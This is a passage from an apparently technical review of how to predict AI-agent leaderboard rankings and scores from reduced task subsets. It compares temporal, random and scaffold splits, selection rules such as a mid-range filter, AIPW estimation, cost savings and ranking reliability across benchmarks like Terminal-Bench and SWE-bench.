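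However, the spread across draws doesn't capture all the uncertainty about future agents. USACO's 13 agents form only 286 groups of three, and 100 draws include a large share of them. More draws would make the average for those 13 agents more precise but add no information about a fourteenth. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones fly, cautions that cross-validation can be very uncertain when there are few independent units. A leaderboard may have fewer independent units than agents, because agents that share a model or a scaffold are not independent.

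Random splits can also be a control for harder tests. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* splits language models by release date at four cutoffs and uses the older models to choose benchmarks and predict the newer models' scores. It then makes 50 random splits of the same models with the same group sizes, so group size can't explain why predictions are worse for the newer models.

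## Training on past agents and predicting later ones

With a temporal split, researchers train only on agents that arrived before the ones whose results they predict. This imitates a live leaderboard better than the other splits do, because whoever runs a leaderboard has no results from future agents. With a random split, researchers may use agents that arrived in March to predict the results of an agent from January.

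Ndzomga uses a version called the expanding window. The researcher

1. sorts the agents by date and takes the earliest ones as the first training agents,
2. chooses tasks and fits a predictor using only the training agents,
3. looks up the next agent's results on the chosen tasks and predicts its rank or full score,
4. compares the prediction with the agent's complete row,
5. adds that row to the training agents, and
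6. repeats steps 2 to 5 until no agents are left.

The test can't cover the earliest agents, because the first predictor has to be trained on their results. Zeng and Papailiopoulos left their earliest models out of the test for this reason. They also left out the latest ones, which they would have predicted from almost the whole table.

### Single cutoffs and rolling windows

There are two common alternatives. With a single cutoff, the researcher picks one date, trains on everything before it and predicts everything after it. With a rolling window, old agents leave the training data as new ones enter. For the 80th agent on a leaderboard that launched with 50, the training agents would be:

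| Version | Training agents |
|---|---|
| Expanding window | 1 to 79 |
| Single cutoff at launch | 1 to 50 |
| Rolling window of 30 agents | 50 to 79 |

A single cutoff tests how long a predictor stays accurate without new data. A rolling window helps when old results have become misleading. Suppose none of the first 50 agents solve a task, but 20 of the next 30 do. The pass rate is 25 percent over all 80 agents, so the mid-range filter drops the task. It is 67 percent over the latest 30, so a filter using only those agents keeps the task. However, pass rates from fewer agents are noisier.

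Zeng and Papailiopoulos sorted their 84 language models by release date into three equal groups and predicted the newest group with smaller errors from the middle group than from the oldest. They did not compare the middle group alone with the middle and oldest groups combined, so we can't tell from this result whether to drop old models when recent ones are available.

Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a rolling window in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* to help developers check whether a change to an agent has changed its score. They take a fixed number of the most recent full runs, group the tasks by how often those runs solved them, and choose the tasks in each group on which the agent behaved most typically. They test the selection only on later runs. With 10 percent of the tasks, the median error stayed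 below 5 percent. However, they had very few later runs to predict, because the model or its settings changed in only six runs and the scaffold in seven.

### How a trend in scores affects the measures

With an expanding window, as in leave-one-agent-out, the researcher has to pool the predictions to compute a rank correlation. Pooling can give a useless predictor a high positive correlation here, whereas in leave-one-agent-out it can produce a negative one.

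Suppose five agents arrive in order with scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the predictor always gives the average of the earlier agents:

| Actual score | Earlier scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 20, 30 | 25 |
| 50 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 35 |

The rank correlation is 1 because both columns rise over time, even though the predictor uses no information about the new agent. R² is −1.7 because every prediction is far too low.

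Ranking agents by their average on the chosen tasks can cause the opposite problem. As agents improve, easy tasks leave the middle range and harder ones enter it. A later agent that solves 55 percent of a hard subset may be better than an earlier one that solved 60 percent of an easier subset, but it would rank lower. A researcher can avoid both problems by ranking each new agent among the training agents on the same tasks and recording how far its predicted rank is from its actual rank.

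### Several changes at once

A new agent may have a new model, a new scaffold and a higher score than any earlier agent. If the prediction is poor, a researcher can't tell from the temporal split alone which of these caused it. The researcher can sort the later agents by whether their model and scaffold already appear in the training data, as Bulut did for other splits, and by whether they beat every earlier agent. The groups will still overlap, since new models are often the strongest.

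*Submodular Benchmark Selection* isolates the effect of time by comparing its temporal split with random splits of the same size. On HELM Lite, a collection of language-model benchmarks, the best method's uncorrected R² was about the same for new models as for random ones. But this R² is measured against the training average, so a method can raise it just by detecting that the new models are better as a group. After a correction for that shared improvement, R² was 0.31 lower for the new models than for the random ones, which means the new models were harder to tell apart. The other methods lost about as much.

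### The first 105 days of Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is Ndzomga's main test of prediction over time. In the 105 days after its launch in October 2025, 51 agents joined the original 50 and brought 17 new types of scaffold, so the launch agents used only about six of the leaderboard's 23. (Ndzomga describes the growth as "about 40%" in one place and as a doubling in another. The counts fit a doubling.)

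An expanding window makes this test easier because a new scaffold is unfamiliar only until its first agent joins the training data. If the agents arrived one at a time, only 17 of the 51 predictions were for an unfamiliar scaffold. With a single cutoff at launch, the 17 new scaffolds would remain unfamiliar throughout the test.

The window also tests predictions only a short way ahead. A new agent arrived about every two days on average, so the training data usually ended only days before the agent being predicted. The high rank correlation on Terminal-Bench (0.975 with the mid-range filter) is therefore good evidence about the next agent, but much weaker evidence about agents three months later. A single cutoff on the same table would test predictions up to 105 days ahead. Ndzomga attributes the good rankings partly to the growing training set, and warns that the chosen tasks become less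 suitable as the agents change.

### Missing dates on the other benchmarks

Ndzomga also reports temporal results for the seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, but does not explain how the runs were dated. Kapoor and colleagues ran the original agents themselves, so the date could be when they ran an agent, when they published its results or when the model's developer released it. These dates can put the runs in different orders. For example, they might have tested an old model in a new scaffold after testing a newer model in an old one.

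The order matters because a temporal split relies on dates to separate earlier agents from later ones. If the team ran the agents in no particular order over a few weeks, sorting by run date would be much like shuffling them. The expanding window would then test training sets of different sizes, without much change over time. There are also few agents to predict, since starting with five of the 13 agents on USACO leaves only eight. Terminal-Bench therefore provides by far the best evidence in the paper about later agents. Ndzomga recommends that leaderboards publish a submission date with every result, which would allow better tests on other benchmarks.

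### Predicting models stronger than any before

Many later agents are no better than earlier ones, so a predictor can do well on average on a temporal split and still fail for the strongest new agents. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested this case for single models rather than agents in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with complete results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from its answers to 50 questions.

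They split the models in two ways. First, they trained on a random 75 percent and predicted the other 25 percent. Then they trained on the weakest half and predicted the strongest 30 percent, so every new model was better than every training model. They repeated both tests 100 times. The table gives average errors in percentage points, including a repeat of the second test with 200 questions:

| Method | How it works | Random split, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
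|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-Sampling | averages the results on random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random-Sampling-Learn | fits ridge regression to random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random-Search-Learn | tries 10,000 random subsets and keeps the best | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Lasso | uses a regression that picks its own questions | 3.6 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Double-Optimize | tunes the questions and the regression together | 3.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
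| PCA | fills in missing results from the main patterns in the table | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor-Points-Weighted | picks a typical question from each cluster and weights it by cluster size | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor-Points-Predictor | picks questions the same way, then fits a regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| P-IRT | uses item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| GP-IRT | combines P-IRT and Anchor-Points-Weighted | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
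| AIPW | corrects the average for unusually easy or hard questions | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On random splits, nine of the ten other methods had a smaller average error than plain random sampling, but for stronger models only AIPW did. Random-Search-Learn went from being the best method to being worse than random sampling on all 19 benchmarks. Even with 200 questions, ridge regression was still off by 11.1 points.

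Random sampling is just as accurate for strong models as for weak ones because it doesn't use other models' results. Ridge regression uses the weak models' results to fit a formula that predicts a full score from 50 answers, and that formula stops working for a model outside their range.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses the other models more cautiously. It predicts the new model's result on every question from the other models' results on that question. If the benchmark has N questions and the new model has answered n of them, the estimate is

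average result on the n questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the n questions)

Suppose a model answers 50 of 1,000 questions and gets 60% right. The average predicted accuracy is 60% for those questions but 56% for the other 950, so the sample was probably a little easy. The estimated accuracy on all 1,000 is 60 + 0.95 × (56 − 60), or 56.2%. If the predictions are uninformative, they are the same for every question, and the estimate is the sample average.

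For stronger models, AIPW beat random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its average advantage shrank from 30 to 13 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the methods, including AIPW, did worse on models whose pattern of right and wrong answers was unlike that of the training models. They also write that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for random splits, where random sampling had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions and the best method had an error of 2.7 points with 50.

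These results are for predicted scores, and Ndzomga's score predictions may have the same weakness because they also use ridge regression. The rank predictions use plain averages over the chosen tasks instead of a regression, but tasks that have become too easy are still a problem for them.

The second split is also a harder test than most real leaderboards, because it leaves out the middle fifth of models and every new model is stronger than all the old ones. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) separately tested training on older models to predict newer ones and training on weaker models to predict stronger ones. Random sampling had an average error of 2.0 points in both tests. TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench, two published methods that use past results, had errors of 2.3 and 2.2 points for newer models and 2.5 and 2.4 for stronger ones.

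These differences are much smaller than those Zhang and colleagues found, and the passage of time explains only part of them. TinyBenchmarks did slightly worse than random sampling even in an ordinary test on text benchmarks, when Ling and colleagues kept 20 percent of the questions. Their main experiments gave each method only five models to learn from.

The paper's own method, BestRand, had the smallest error in both tests, at 1.7 points. It runs a few models on a pool of questions, draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. A new model's estimated score is its average on that subset. BestRand uses the earlier models' results to avoid an unrepresentative subset, but not to adjust the new model's score.

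### Holding out the strongest agents

The same test would be easy to run for agents. Using only the existing Terminal-Bench result table, a researcher could sort the 101 agents by full score, use the weakest 50 to choose tasks and fit a predictor, and then predict the scores of the strongest 30. None of the agent studies described so far reports this test.

Holding out the best agents would probably be a hard test for the mid-range filter. Suppose the best two of ten agents solve a task, along with two agents ranked below third. The task's pass rate is 40 percent, and it separates the second-best agent from the third. If the researcher holds out the best three agents, only two of the remaining seven solve the task, so its pass rate falls to 29 percent and the filter drops it.

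Item response theory can be used to estimate how much a jump in ability matters. Suppose a new agent's log-odds of success are 2 higher than an average agent's on every task. On the chosen tasks, an average agent has a 30 to 70 percent chance of success, and the new one has a 76 to 95 percent chance. Where the average agent has a 50 percent chance, the new one has an 88 percent chance, and one result gives less than half as much information about its ability as it would for the average agent. The filter dropped tasks where the average agent has a 10 percent chance, but the new agent has a 45 percent chance on them, so they would be among the most useful for measuring its ability.

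Since the strongest agents often have similar scores, the average error in points would be a better measure here than R².

### The 2025 forecasts of agent scores

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the scores of agents that did not exist yet. With nothing to run, the method they used in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* started from the release date alone. It first predicted the best models' Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and then turned the rating into a benchmark score:

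Elo = c × date + d

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo + b))

The second formula gives an S-shaped curve that levels off at 0 and 100 percent. Pimpale and colleagues tested this method and five others on 38 language models and six ordinary benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and used an expanding window, predicting each group after the first from all the earlier ones. For the best models of each period, this method's typical error was 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from dates. A method that replaced Elo with a summary of other benchmark scores did best, at 8.2, but those scores were not always available for the newest models.

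They then applied the Elo method to agents. For SWE-bench Verified, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold and collected the best public results. The scaffold made a large difference, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple one and 62.2% in the best public one. For early 2026, they forecast scores of about 55% in a simple scaffold and 85% in the best ones, though the paper also gives these figures as 54% and 87%. They expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

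The forecast for the best agents was slightly high, as Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. The same model solved about 74% of the tasks with mini-SWE-agent on the benchmark's own leaderboard, although the comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages. Even so, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds seems to have shrunk from about 29 points to about seven.

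The test on past data could not have revealed this, because it used ordinary benchmarks with no scaffolds. It also covered short periods, some only two months long, while the forecasts were for almost a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues did warn that their forecasts might be too low, because they did not account for new models trained to reason at length before answering.

### Keeping a reduced leaderboard valid

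A leaderboard that runs new agents on only some of its tasks needs a way to tell when those tasks have stopped working. Ndzomga proposes these rules:

1. Start with complete runs of at least five to ten agents. About 15 are needed for stable results.
2. Choose the mid-range tasks, run new agents only on those and publish ranks rather than raw averages.
3. Keep the same tasks, but occasionally run an agent on the full benchmark.
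4. Choose the tasks again if ρ between the subset and full rankings falls below 0.75.
5. If the leaderboard also publishes predicted scores, refit the ridge regression after every five to ten agents.

Five agents give only a very rough estimate of a task's pass rate. With five, the filter keeps a task only when two or three of them solve it. If each agent has an even chance of solving the task, the filter wrongly drops it 38 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for ten agents. Ndzomga argues that mistakes near the edges of the range matter little, but with five agents the filter also often drops tasks in the middle.

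More seriously, the temporal test did not follow these rules. It added each agent's complete row to the training data and chose the tasks again at every step. A leaderboard that follows the rules gets complete rows only from its occasional full runs, so it can't update the pass rates of the dropped tasks or refit the regression with every new agent. The published temporal results are therefore probably too optimistic for a reduced leaderboard. A closer test would choose the tasks once, using the results of the 50 launch agents, and keep the same tasks for all 51 later agents.

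### How soon the check would notice a jump

The threshold of 0.75 is very lenient if ρ covers every agent with a complete run. Suppose 100 old agents are in exactly the right order and ten stronger ones arrive. If the subset ranks those ten completely backwards, ρ is still 0.998. In general, if the top k of n agents are in reverse order and the rest are correct, ρ is about

1 − 2(k/n)³

This reaches 0.75 only when k is half of n. The top half of the leaderboard could be in almost exactly reverse order before the check triggered a request for new tasks.

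Using only recent agents makes the check more sensitive but much noisier. With three agents, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers ρ to 0.5 and sets off the alarm, even if their scores are nearly the same. Five agents are a little better, since even two separate swaps give 0.8. But full runs are rare by design. If Terminal-Bench had fully run every tenth new agent, collecting five would have taken about 100 days, nearly the whole period that Ndzomga studied.

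CORE-Bench Hard results changed much faster than that. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published its first results for Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, according to *Insights*, the leaderboard's page of updates. The following week, the team learned from an outsider, Nicholas Carlini, rather than from a scheduled check, that an updated scaffold using Claude Code scored much higher. The improvement was so large that they declared the benchmark solved by December 3. According to Princeton University's *HAL* site, correcting some grading errors by hand raised the score further, so part of an apparent jump can come from the grading.

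Results on the subset can give a faster warning, and every new agent produces them without extra runs. Ndzomga notes that a large jump in ability appears as a sudden rise in success on the mid-range tasks. Leaderboard operators could run the full benchmark on any agent that solves, say, 90 percent of these tasks, without waiting for ρ to fall.

That would still miss an agent that makes progress only on the dropped tasks, perhaps because its scaffold has a new tool. Adding back a few of the dropped tasks at random would help. Suppose no earlier agent solved any of 40 dropped tasks, and a new agent can solve 16 of them. Running the new agent on five of the 40, chosen at random, gives a 94 percent chance of at least one success, which would be a good reason for a full run. Random tasks would also let evaluators correct predicted scores as AIPW does.

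Benchmarks eventually need new tasks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, lists prediction for newer and more capable models as an unsolved problem and suggests combining shorter benchmarks with regular repairs. In Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks*, Ryan Marten describes how to do this by giving every task a version number. If a change doesn't affect scores, the old results stay on the leaderboard. If only the grading changes, the team regrades the saved work, and if the task's environment changes substantially, the team reruns the agents. The team can also drop tasks that nearly every agent solves and add harder ones.

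This keeps old agents comparable with new ones, but the mid-range filter can use an added task only after earlier agents have been run on it. Those runs cost money, and some old models may no longer be available.

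## The five protocols compared on the same eight benchmarks

Studies that use different splits usually differ in their benchmarks and prediction methods too, so comparing their results doesn't show which split is hardest. Ndzomga ran five splits on the same eight benchmarks, with the same six rules for choosing tasks. The eight result tables range from 13 agents on USACO to 101 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and have 284 rows in total.

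The main results are averages over the benchmarks. "Best" uses whichever rule did best on each benchmark, and "average" is the average over the rules:

| Split | Best ρ | Average ρ | Best τ | Average τ | Best R² | Average R² | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-agent-out | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 8 |
| Leave-one-agent-out, within a scaffold | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 8 |
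| Random 20 percent | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 8 |
| Temporal expanding window | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 8 |
| Leave-one-scaffold-out | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 7 |

The rankings are much steadier than the scores. The best τ never falls below 0.80, so at least about 90 percent of pairs are in the right order, ignoring ties. The best R² falls from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. On a leaderboard whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.90 means a typical error of about 4.7 points, and an R² of 0.65 means about 8.9.

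Ndzomga concludes that a reduced benchmark can give reliable rankings even when its score predictions are poor. However, the rankings in the table come from plain averages over the chosen tasks, while the scores come from ridge regression, which did badly on unusually strong models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Some of the fall in R² may therefore be due to ridge regression, not to scores being harder to predict than rankings. Ranking the agents by their ridge predictions too would help show how much of the fall is due to the method.

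### Which split is hardest depends on the measure

The random split has the lowest R², leave-one-scaffold-out has the lowest τ, and the random and temporal splits tie for the lowest ρ. The random split's low R² is the oddest result in the table, because that split adds no deliberate shift. If R² fell only because the held-out agents differ from the training agents, the random split should do nearly as well as leave-one-agent-out.

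The likely cause is the small number of held-out agents. Suppose R² would be 0.90 on every benchmark if many agents were held out, scores follow a bell curve, and the researcher averages R² over the draws. With a fifth of the agents held out, the expected R² is then about 0.81 on the seven benchmarks other than USACO. On USACO, a fifth is three agents, so few that R² can be very negative. An average of −1.3 there would bring the overall figure down to 0.54.

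The size of the held-out group affects τ much less, and the best τ is lower for the splits that add a shift. It is 0.80 or 0.81 for the scaffold and temporal splits, compared with 0.84 to 0.87 for the other three, which means roughly two to three more pairs in every hundred are ranked in the wrong order.

### Most of the temporal drop comes from one benchmark

The best ρ is 0.05 lower for the temporal split than for leave-one-agent-out, but this is almost entirely due to SciCode, which has too few mid-range tasks to appear in the filter's detailed results:

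| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Reduction | ρ, leave-one-agent-out | ρ, leave-one-scaffold-out | ρ, temporal | Median saving per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 56% | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.975 | not published |
| GAIA | 82 of 165 | 50% | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.974 | $70 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 21 of 50 | 58% | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.968 | $95 |
| USACO | 93 of 307 | 70% | 0.940 | – | 0.950 | $39 |
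| TAU-bench Airline | 28 of 50 | 44% | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.945 | $10 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 67% | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.903 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 95 of 300 | 68% | 0.939 | 0.909 | 0.930 | $189 |
| Average | | 63% of all tasks | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.949 | |

On these seven benchmarks, the filter ranked agents as well under the temporal split as under leave-one-agent-out. The best rule on each benchmark does at least as well as the filter, so the average over all eight can be 0.90 only if SciCode's best temporal ρ is below 0.6. The table shows no sign that later agents were harder to rank on the other seven, although the window extended only a short way ahead.

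The filter's ρ is slightly lower when a scaffold is held out than under leave-one-agent-out on all six benchmarks that have both results. The average over those six falls from 0.948 to 0.931, with a drop of 0.002 on Terminal-Bench and 0.030 on both GAIA and Online Mind2Web. If the two splits were equally hard, the chance of all six differences going this way would be about one in 64.

The appendix reports a temporal ρ of 0.921, only 0.01 below leave-one-agent-out. That doesn't match the main table, where the two values are 0.90 and 0.95, or the filter's averages of 0.949 and 0.947. The appendix also reports ρ above 0.90 under leave-one-scaffold-out. This is true of the average, but on SWE-bench Verified Mini the filter's ρ is 0.896.

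### Choosing the winning rule afterwards

The "best" columns are a little optimistic, because a leaderboard's operators have to choose a rule before they know which one will work best. The five best values of ρ average 0.93, while the mid-range filter alone averages 0.91 over all the benchmarks, including SciCode. For R², the averages are 0.74 and 0.67, so choosing the rule afterwards improves predictions of rankings only a little and predictions of scores somewhat more.

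The "average" columns are also too favorable, because they seem to leave out the rule that selects the hardest tasks. Ndzomga reports these averages for each rule across all the splits:

| Rule | Average ρ |
|---|---|
| Mid-range | 0.910 |
| Easiest | 0.894 |
| Stratified | 0.875 |
| Greedy | 0.842 |
| Random | 0.816 |
| Hardest | 0.638 |

The average ρ of all six is 0.83, lower than the average for any of the five splits in the main table. Without the hardest-task rule it is 0.87, which is consistent with the table's averages. Including that rule would have lowered the average R² far more than the average ρ, since the rule's own R² is −3.36.

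### How the selection rules compare

The next table gives each rule's average ρ on each benchmark. The random column is the average over 100 draws, followed by the worst and best draw under any split. The bottom row is a new calculation:

| Benchmark | Mid-range | Easiest | Greedy | Stratified | Random | Worst and best random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.962, 0.991 |
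| GAIA | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.872, 0.987 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.903 | 0.695, 0.977 |
| USACO | 0.938 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.914 | 0.924 | 0.700, 0.995 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.708, 0.957 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.741 | 0.780 | 0.588, 0.910 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.921 | 0.913 | 0.612 | 0.798 | 0.808 | 0.543, 0.962 |
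| SciCode | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.753 | – | 0.364 | −0.189, 0.734 |
| Average without SciCode | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.857 | 0.877 | 0.885 | |

The mid-range filter has the highest ρ on five of the eight benchmarks. Ndzomga writes that it is within 0.01 of the best rule on the other three, but on SciCode the gap is 0.017.

On the seven benchmarks where both have results, random selection is slightly ahead of stratified selection, at 0.885 against 0.877. It also beats greedy selection on those seven. Ndzomga reports that stratified selection is better than random, with an average of 0.875 against 0.816, but this comparison is misleading because random selection's average includes SciCode, by far its worst benchmark, where the stratified rule has no result.

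Greedy selection does best on Terminal-Bench, which has the most agents to learn from. It does worst on Online Mind2Web, where it chooses among 300 tasks using the results of 22 agents, and its ρ under one split was 0.56. This pattern would be expected if the search selects tasks that match by chance instead of informative ones. Greedy selection also chooses tasks to maximize R², so judging it by ρ puts it at a disadvantage.

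A greedy search doesn't always do badly. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used one to pick five tasks for each of a benchmark's eight dimensions, with results for 25 systems. Picking a fixed number per dimension probably left the search less room to overfit. The researchers selected tasks using half of the systems and scored the other half, and repeated this 40 times. The choice of tasks reduced the error in the scores but did little for the ranking, since almost any balanced subset of that size kept most of the order.

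### Why the easiest tasks do almost as well

Most of these benchmarks are so hard that their easiest tasks are of medium difficulty. On CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, the easiest-task rule and the mid-range filter select exactly the same tasks when applied to all the agents. The overlap is 95 percent on SWE-bench Verified Mini and 93 percent on TAU-bench Airline, and between 56 and 62 percent on Terminal-Bench, GAIA and Online Mind2Web.

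The two rules differ substantially only on USACO, where their overlap is 14 percent. Many USACO tasks have pass rates above 70 percent, and the mid-range filter beats the easiest-task rule there by 0.077. Ndzomga finds that the filter's advantage shrinks as the overlap grows, with a correlation of −0.71, but this correlation depends heavily on USACO. When I recalculate it from the averages in the table above, it is −0.81 with USACO and −0.37 without it, and seven benchmarks are too few to distinguish −0.37 from zero.

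Ndzomga argues that both rules work because they exclude the hardest tasks, and that the tasks a rule excludes matter more than the ones it keeps. The hardest-task rule failed, which supports this argument. The evidence for also excluding the easiest tasks is weaker because it comes mainly from one benchmark with 13 agents.

### How much luck a random subset involves

Ndzomga rejects random selection because a single draw can be very bad. The worst draw on Online Mind2Web had a ρ of 0.543, while the filter never fell below 0.87 outside SciCode. But the comparison is uneven, because the worst random result is the lowest of several hundred draws (100 per split), while the filter has only one result per split.

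A fairer comparison is how often a random subset ranks agents as well as the filter does. Ndzomga reports standard deviations of ρ across draws from 0.003 on Terminal-Bench to 0.147 on SciCode. If ρ roughly follows a bell curve, between a quarter and a half of random subsets would match the filter on Terminal-Bench, GAIA, SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO, but fewer than 4 percent would on TAU-bench Airline, CORE-Bench Hard and Online Mind2Web.

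The difference fits how strongly the tasks correlate with each other. The average correlation is 0.10 or less on the three benchmarks where the filter clearly wins, so the choice of tasks matters much more there than on Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench the average is 0.30, so almost any 39 tasks will do, and the filter offers almost no gain over a random draw on benchmarks like it.

### What the filter saves

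The filter removes between 44 and 70 percent of a benchmark's tasks. Savings on individual runs range from $38 to $234 on SWE-bench Verified Mini and from $40 to $238 on GAIA. Ndzomga calculates these savings by assuming that every task costs the same, so removing 58 percent of the tasks is counted as saving 58 percent of the money.

Hard tasks usually cost more because agents take more steps before they fail. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) recalculated the cost of 34 runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini. An attempt cost an average of $2.59 on the 27 mid-range tasks and $4.38 on the 20 harder ones. A full run cost about $159, including $70 for the mid-range tasks. Running only the mid-range tasks would have cut the number of tasks by 44 percent and the cost by 56 percent, so Ndzomga's figure for this benchmark is probably too low.

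The same difference can mislead a company that uses the subset to budget for an agent. Srinivasan and Menzies found that multiplying the average cost of mid-range tasks by the number of tasks underestimated the cost of a full run by 20.4 percent. With randomly chosen tasks, the underestimate was 1.5 percent.

The number of tasks in the range also depends on which agents are in the table. It was 27 of 48 in this study and 21 of 50 in Ndzomga's, which used a different set of runs. With few agents, removing even one has a visible effect. On USACO, the filter keeps a task if four to nine of the 13 agents solve it, but with 12 agents the range is four to eight. This probably helps explain why the filter keeps 93 tasks when it uses every agent but only 81 on average during the tests.

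Ndzomga chose the 30 to 70 percent range in advance and later tried other ranges with SciCode excluded. The original range gave a ρ of 0.95 and removed 60 percent of the tasks on average. A range of 10 to 90 percent gave a ρ of about 0.98 but removed only about 30 percent of the tasks. A range of 45 to 55 percent removed about 90 percent, but the correlations were lower and more variable. Some of the improvement from a wider range is automatic, because the subset contains more of the full benchmark.

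### SciCode and the reliability of the full ranking

SciCode has only four mid-range tasks, and each agent attempts each task once, so the 24 agents can have only five different averages and many of them tie. Ndzomga's advice for such benchmarks is inconsistent, because the same section suggests widening the range and lists them as cases where the method is unsuitable. Presumably the method is unsuitable only if widening the range doesn't help.

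A better choice of tasks might not help much, because even the full benchmark barely ranks these agents. Srinivasan and Menzies compared every pair of runs on seven benchmarks using McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks that one agent solved and the other didn't. If both agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that solved such a task. The probability that the same agent solved all six of six such tasks is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold, but with only five tasks the probability is above it. On a benchmark with n tasks, two agents' scores must therefore differ by at least 6/n for the difference to be significant, which is 9.2 points on SciCode. All 38 runs in their data had scores within 9.2 points of one another.

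After correcting for the number of comparisons, they could not tell any two SciCode runs apart. The share of pairs they could not distinguish was also large on some other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs | Tasks | Pairs too close to call | Smallest difference that could pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 15 | 307 | 22% | 2.0 points |
| GAIA | 35 | 165 | 32% | 3.6 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 | 48 | 40% | 12.5 points |
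| CORE-Bench Hard | 61 | 45 | 68% | 13.3 points |
| TAU-bench Airline | 47 | 50 | 80% | 12.0 points |
| SciCode | 38 | 65 | 100% | 9.2 points |

On TAU-bench Airline, Ndzomga's mid-range subset reproduces the full ranking with a ρ of 0.944, but the order of most pairs in that ranking could be due to luck. The subset contains more than half of the tasks, so much of the same luck affects both rankings. If every agent were run again on the full benchmark, the new ranking might match the published one less closely than the subset's ranking does. Ndzomga could not test this, because few of the agents had more than one run.

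Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, are more optimistic about rankings of complete agents. They analyzed 22 benchmarks, including all nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and estimated that 93.5% to 99.4% of the variation between agents reflects real differences in ability. The two findings are compatible, because a ranking can reliably separate strong agents from weak ones without reliably ordering agents that rank next to each other. Correcting for thousands of comparisons also makes McNemar's test stricter.

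The formula used by Hardy and colleagues also helps explain why small subsets work at all. If S is the variation due to real differences and N is the noise from a single task, the reliability with k tasks is

S / (S + N/k)

Ndzomga's filter keeps 37 percent of the tasks overall. Keeping a random 37 percent would lower a reliability of 0.994 to 0.984, and one of 0.935 to 0.84, so even a random selection preserves most of the information about which agents are better.

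### Later tests of the mid-range rule

*Evaluating More with Less* tested a version of the filter on ten benchmarks, seven of which have the same number of agents as in Ndzomga's study. For each held-out agent, it selected the 20 percent of tasks with pass rates closest to 50 percent among the other agents, and used the held-out agent's average on those tasks as its predicted score.

The mid-range rule had a larger median error than random sampling on eight of the ten benchmarks. Its error was 31.1 points on CORE-Bench Hard and 13.8 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 9.3 and 7.7 for random sampling. The error was largest on CORE-Bench Hard because the typical agent solves only 23 percent of its tasks, so tasks that half the agents solve are far too easy to represent the benchmark. The rule did better than random sampling on GAIA and TAU-bench Airline, where typical scores are closer to 50 percent.

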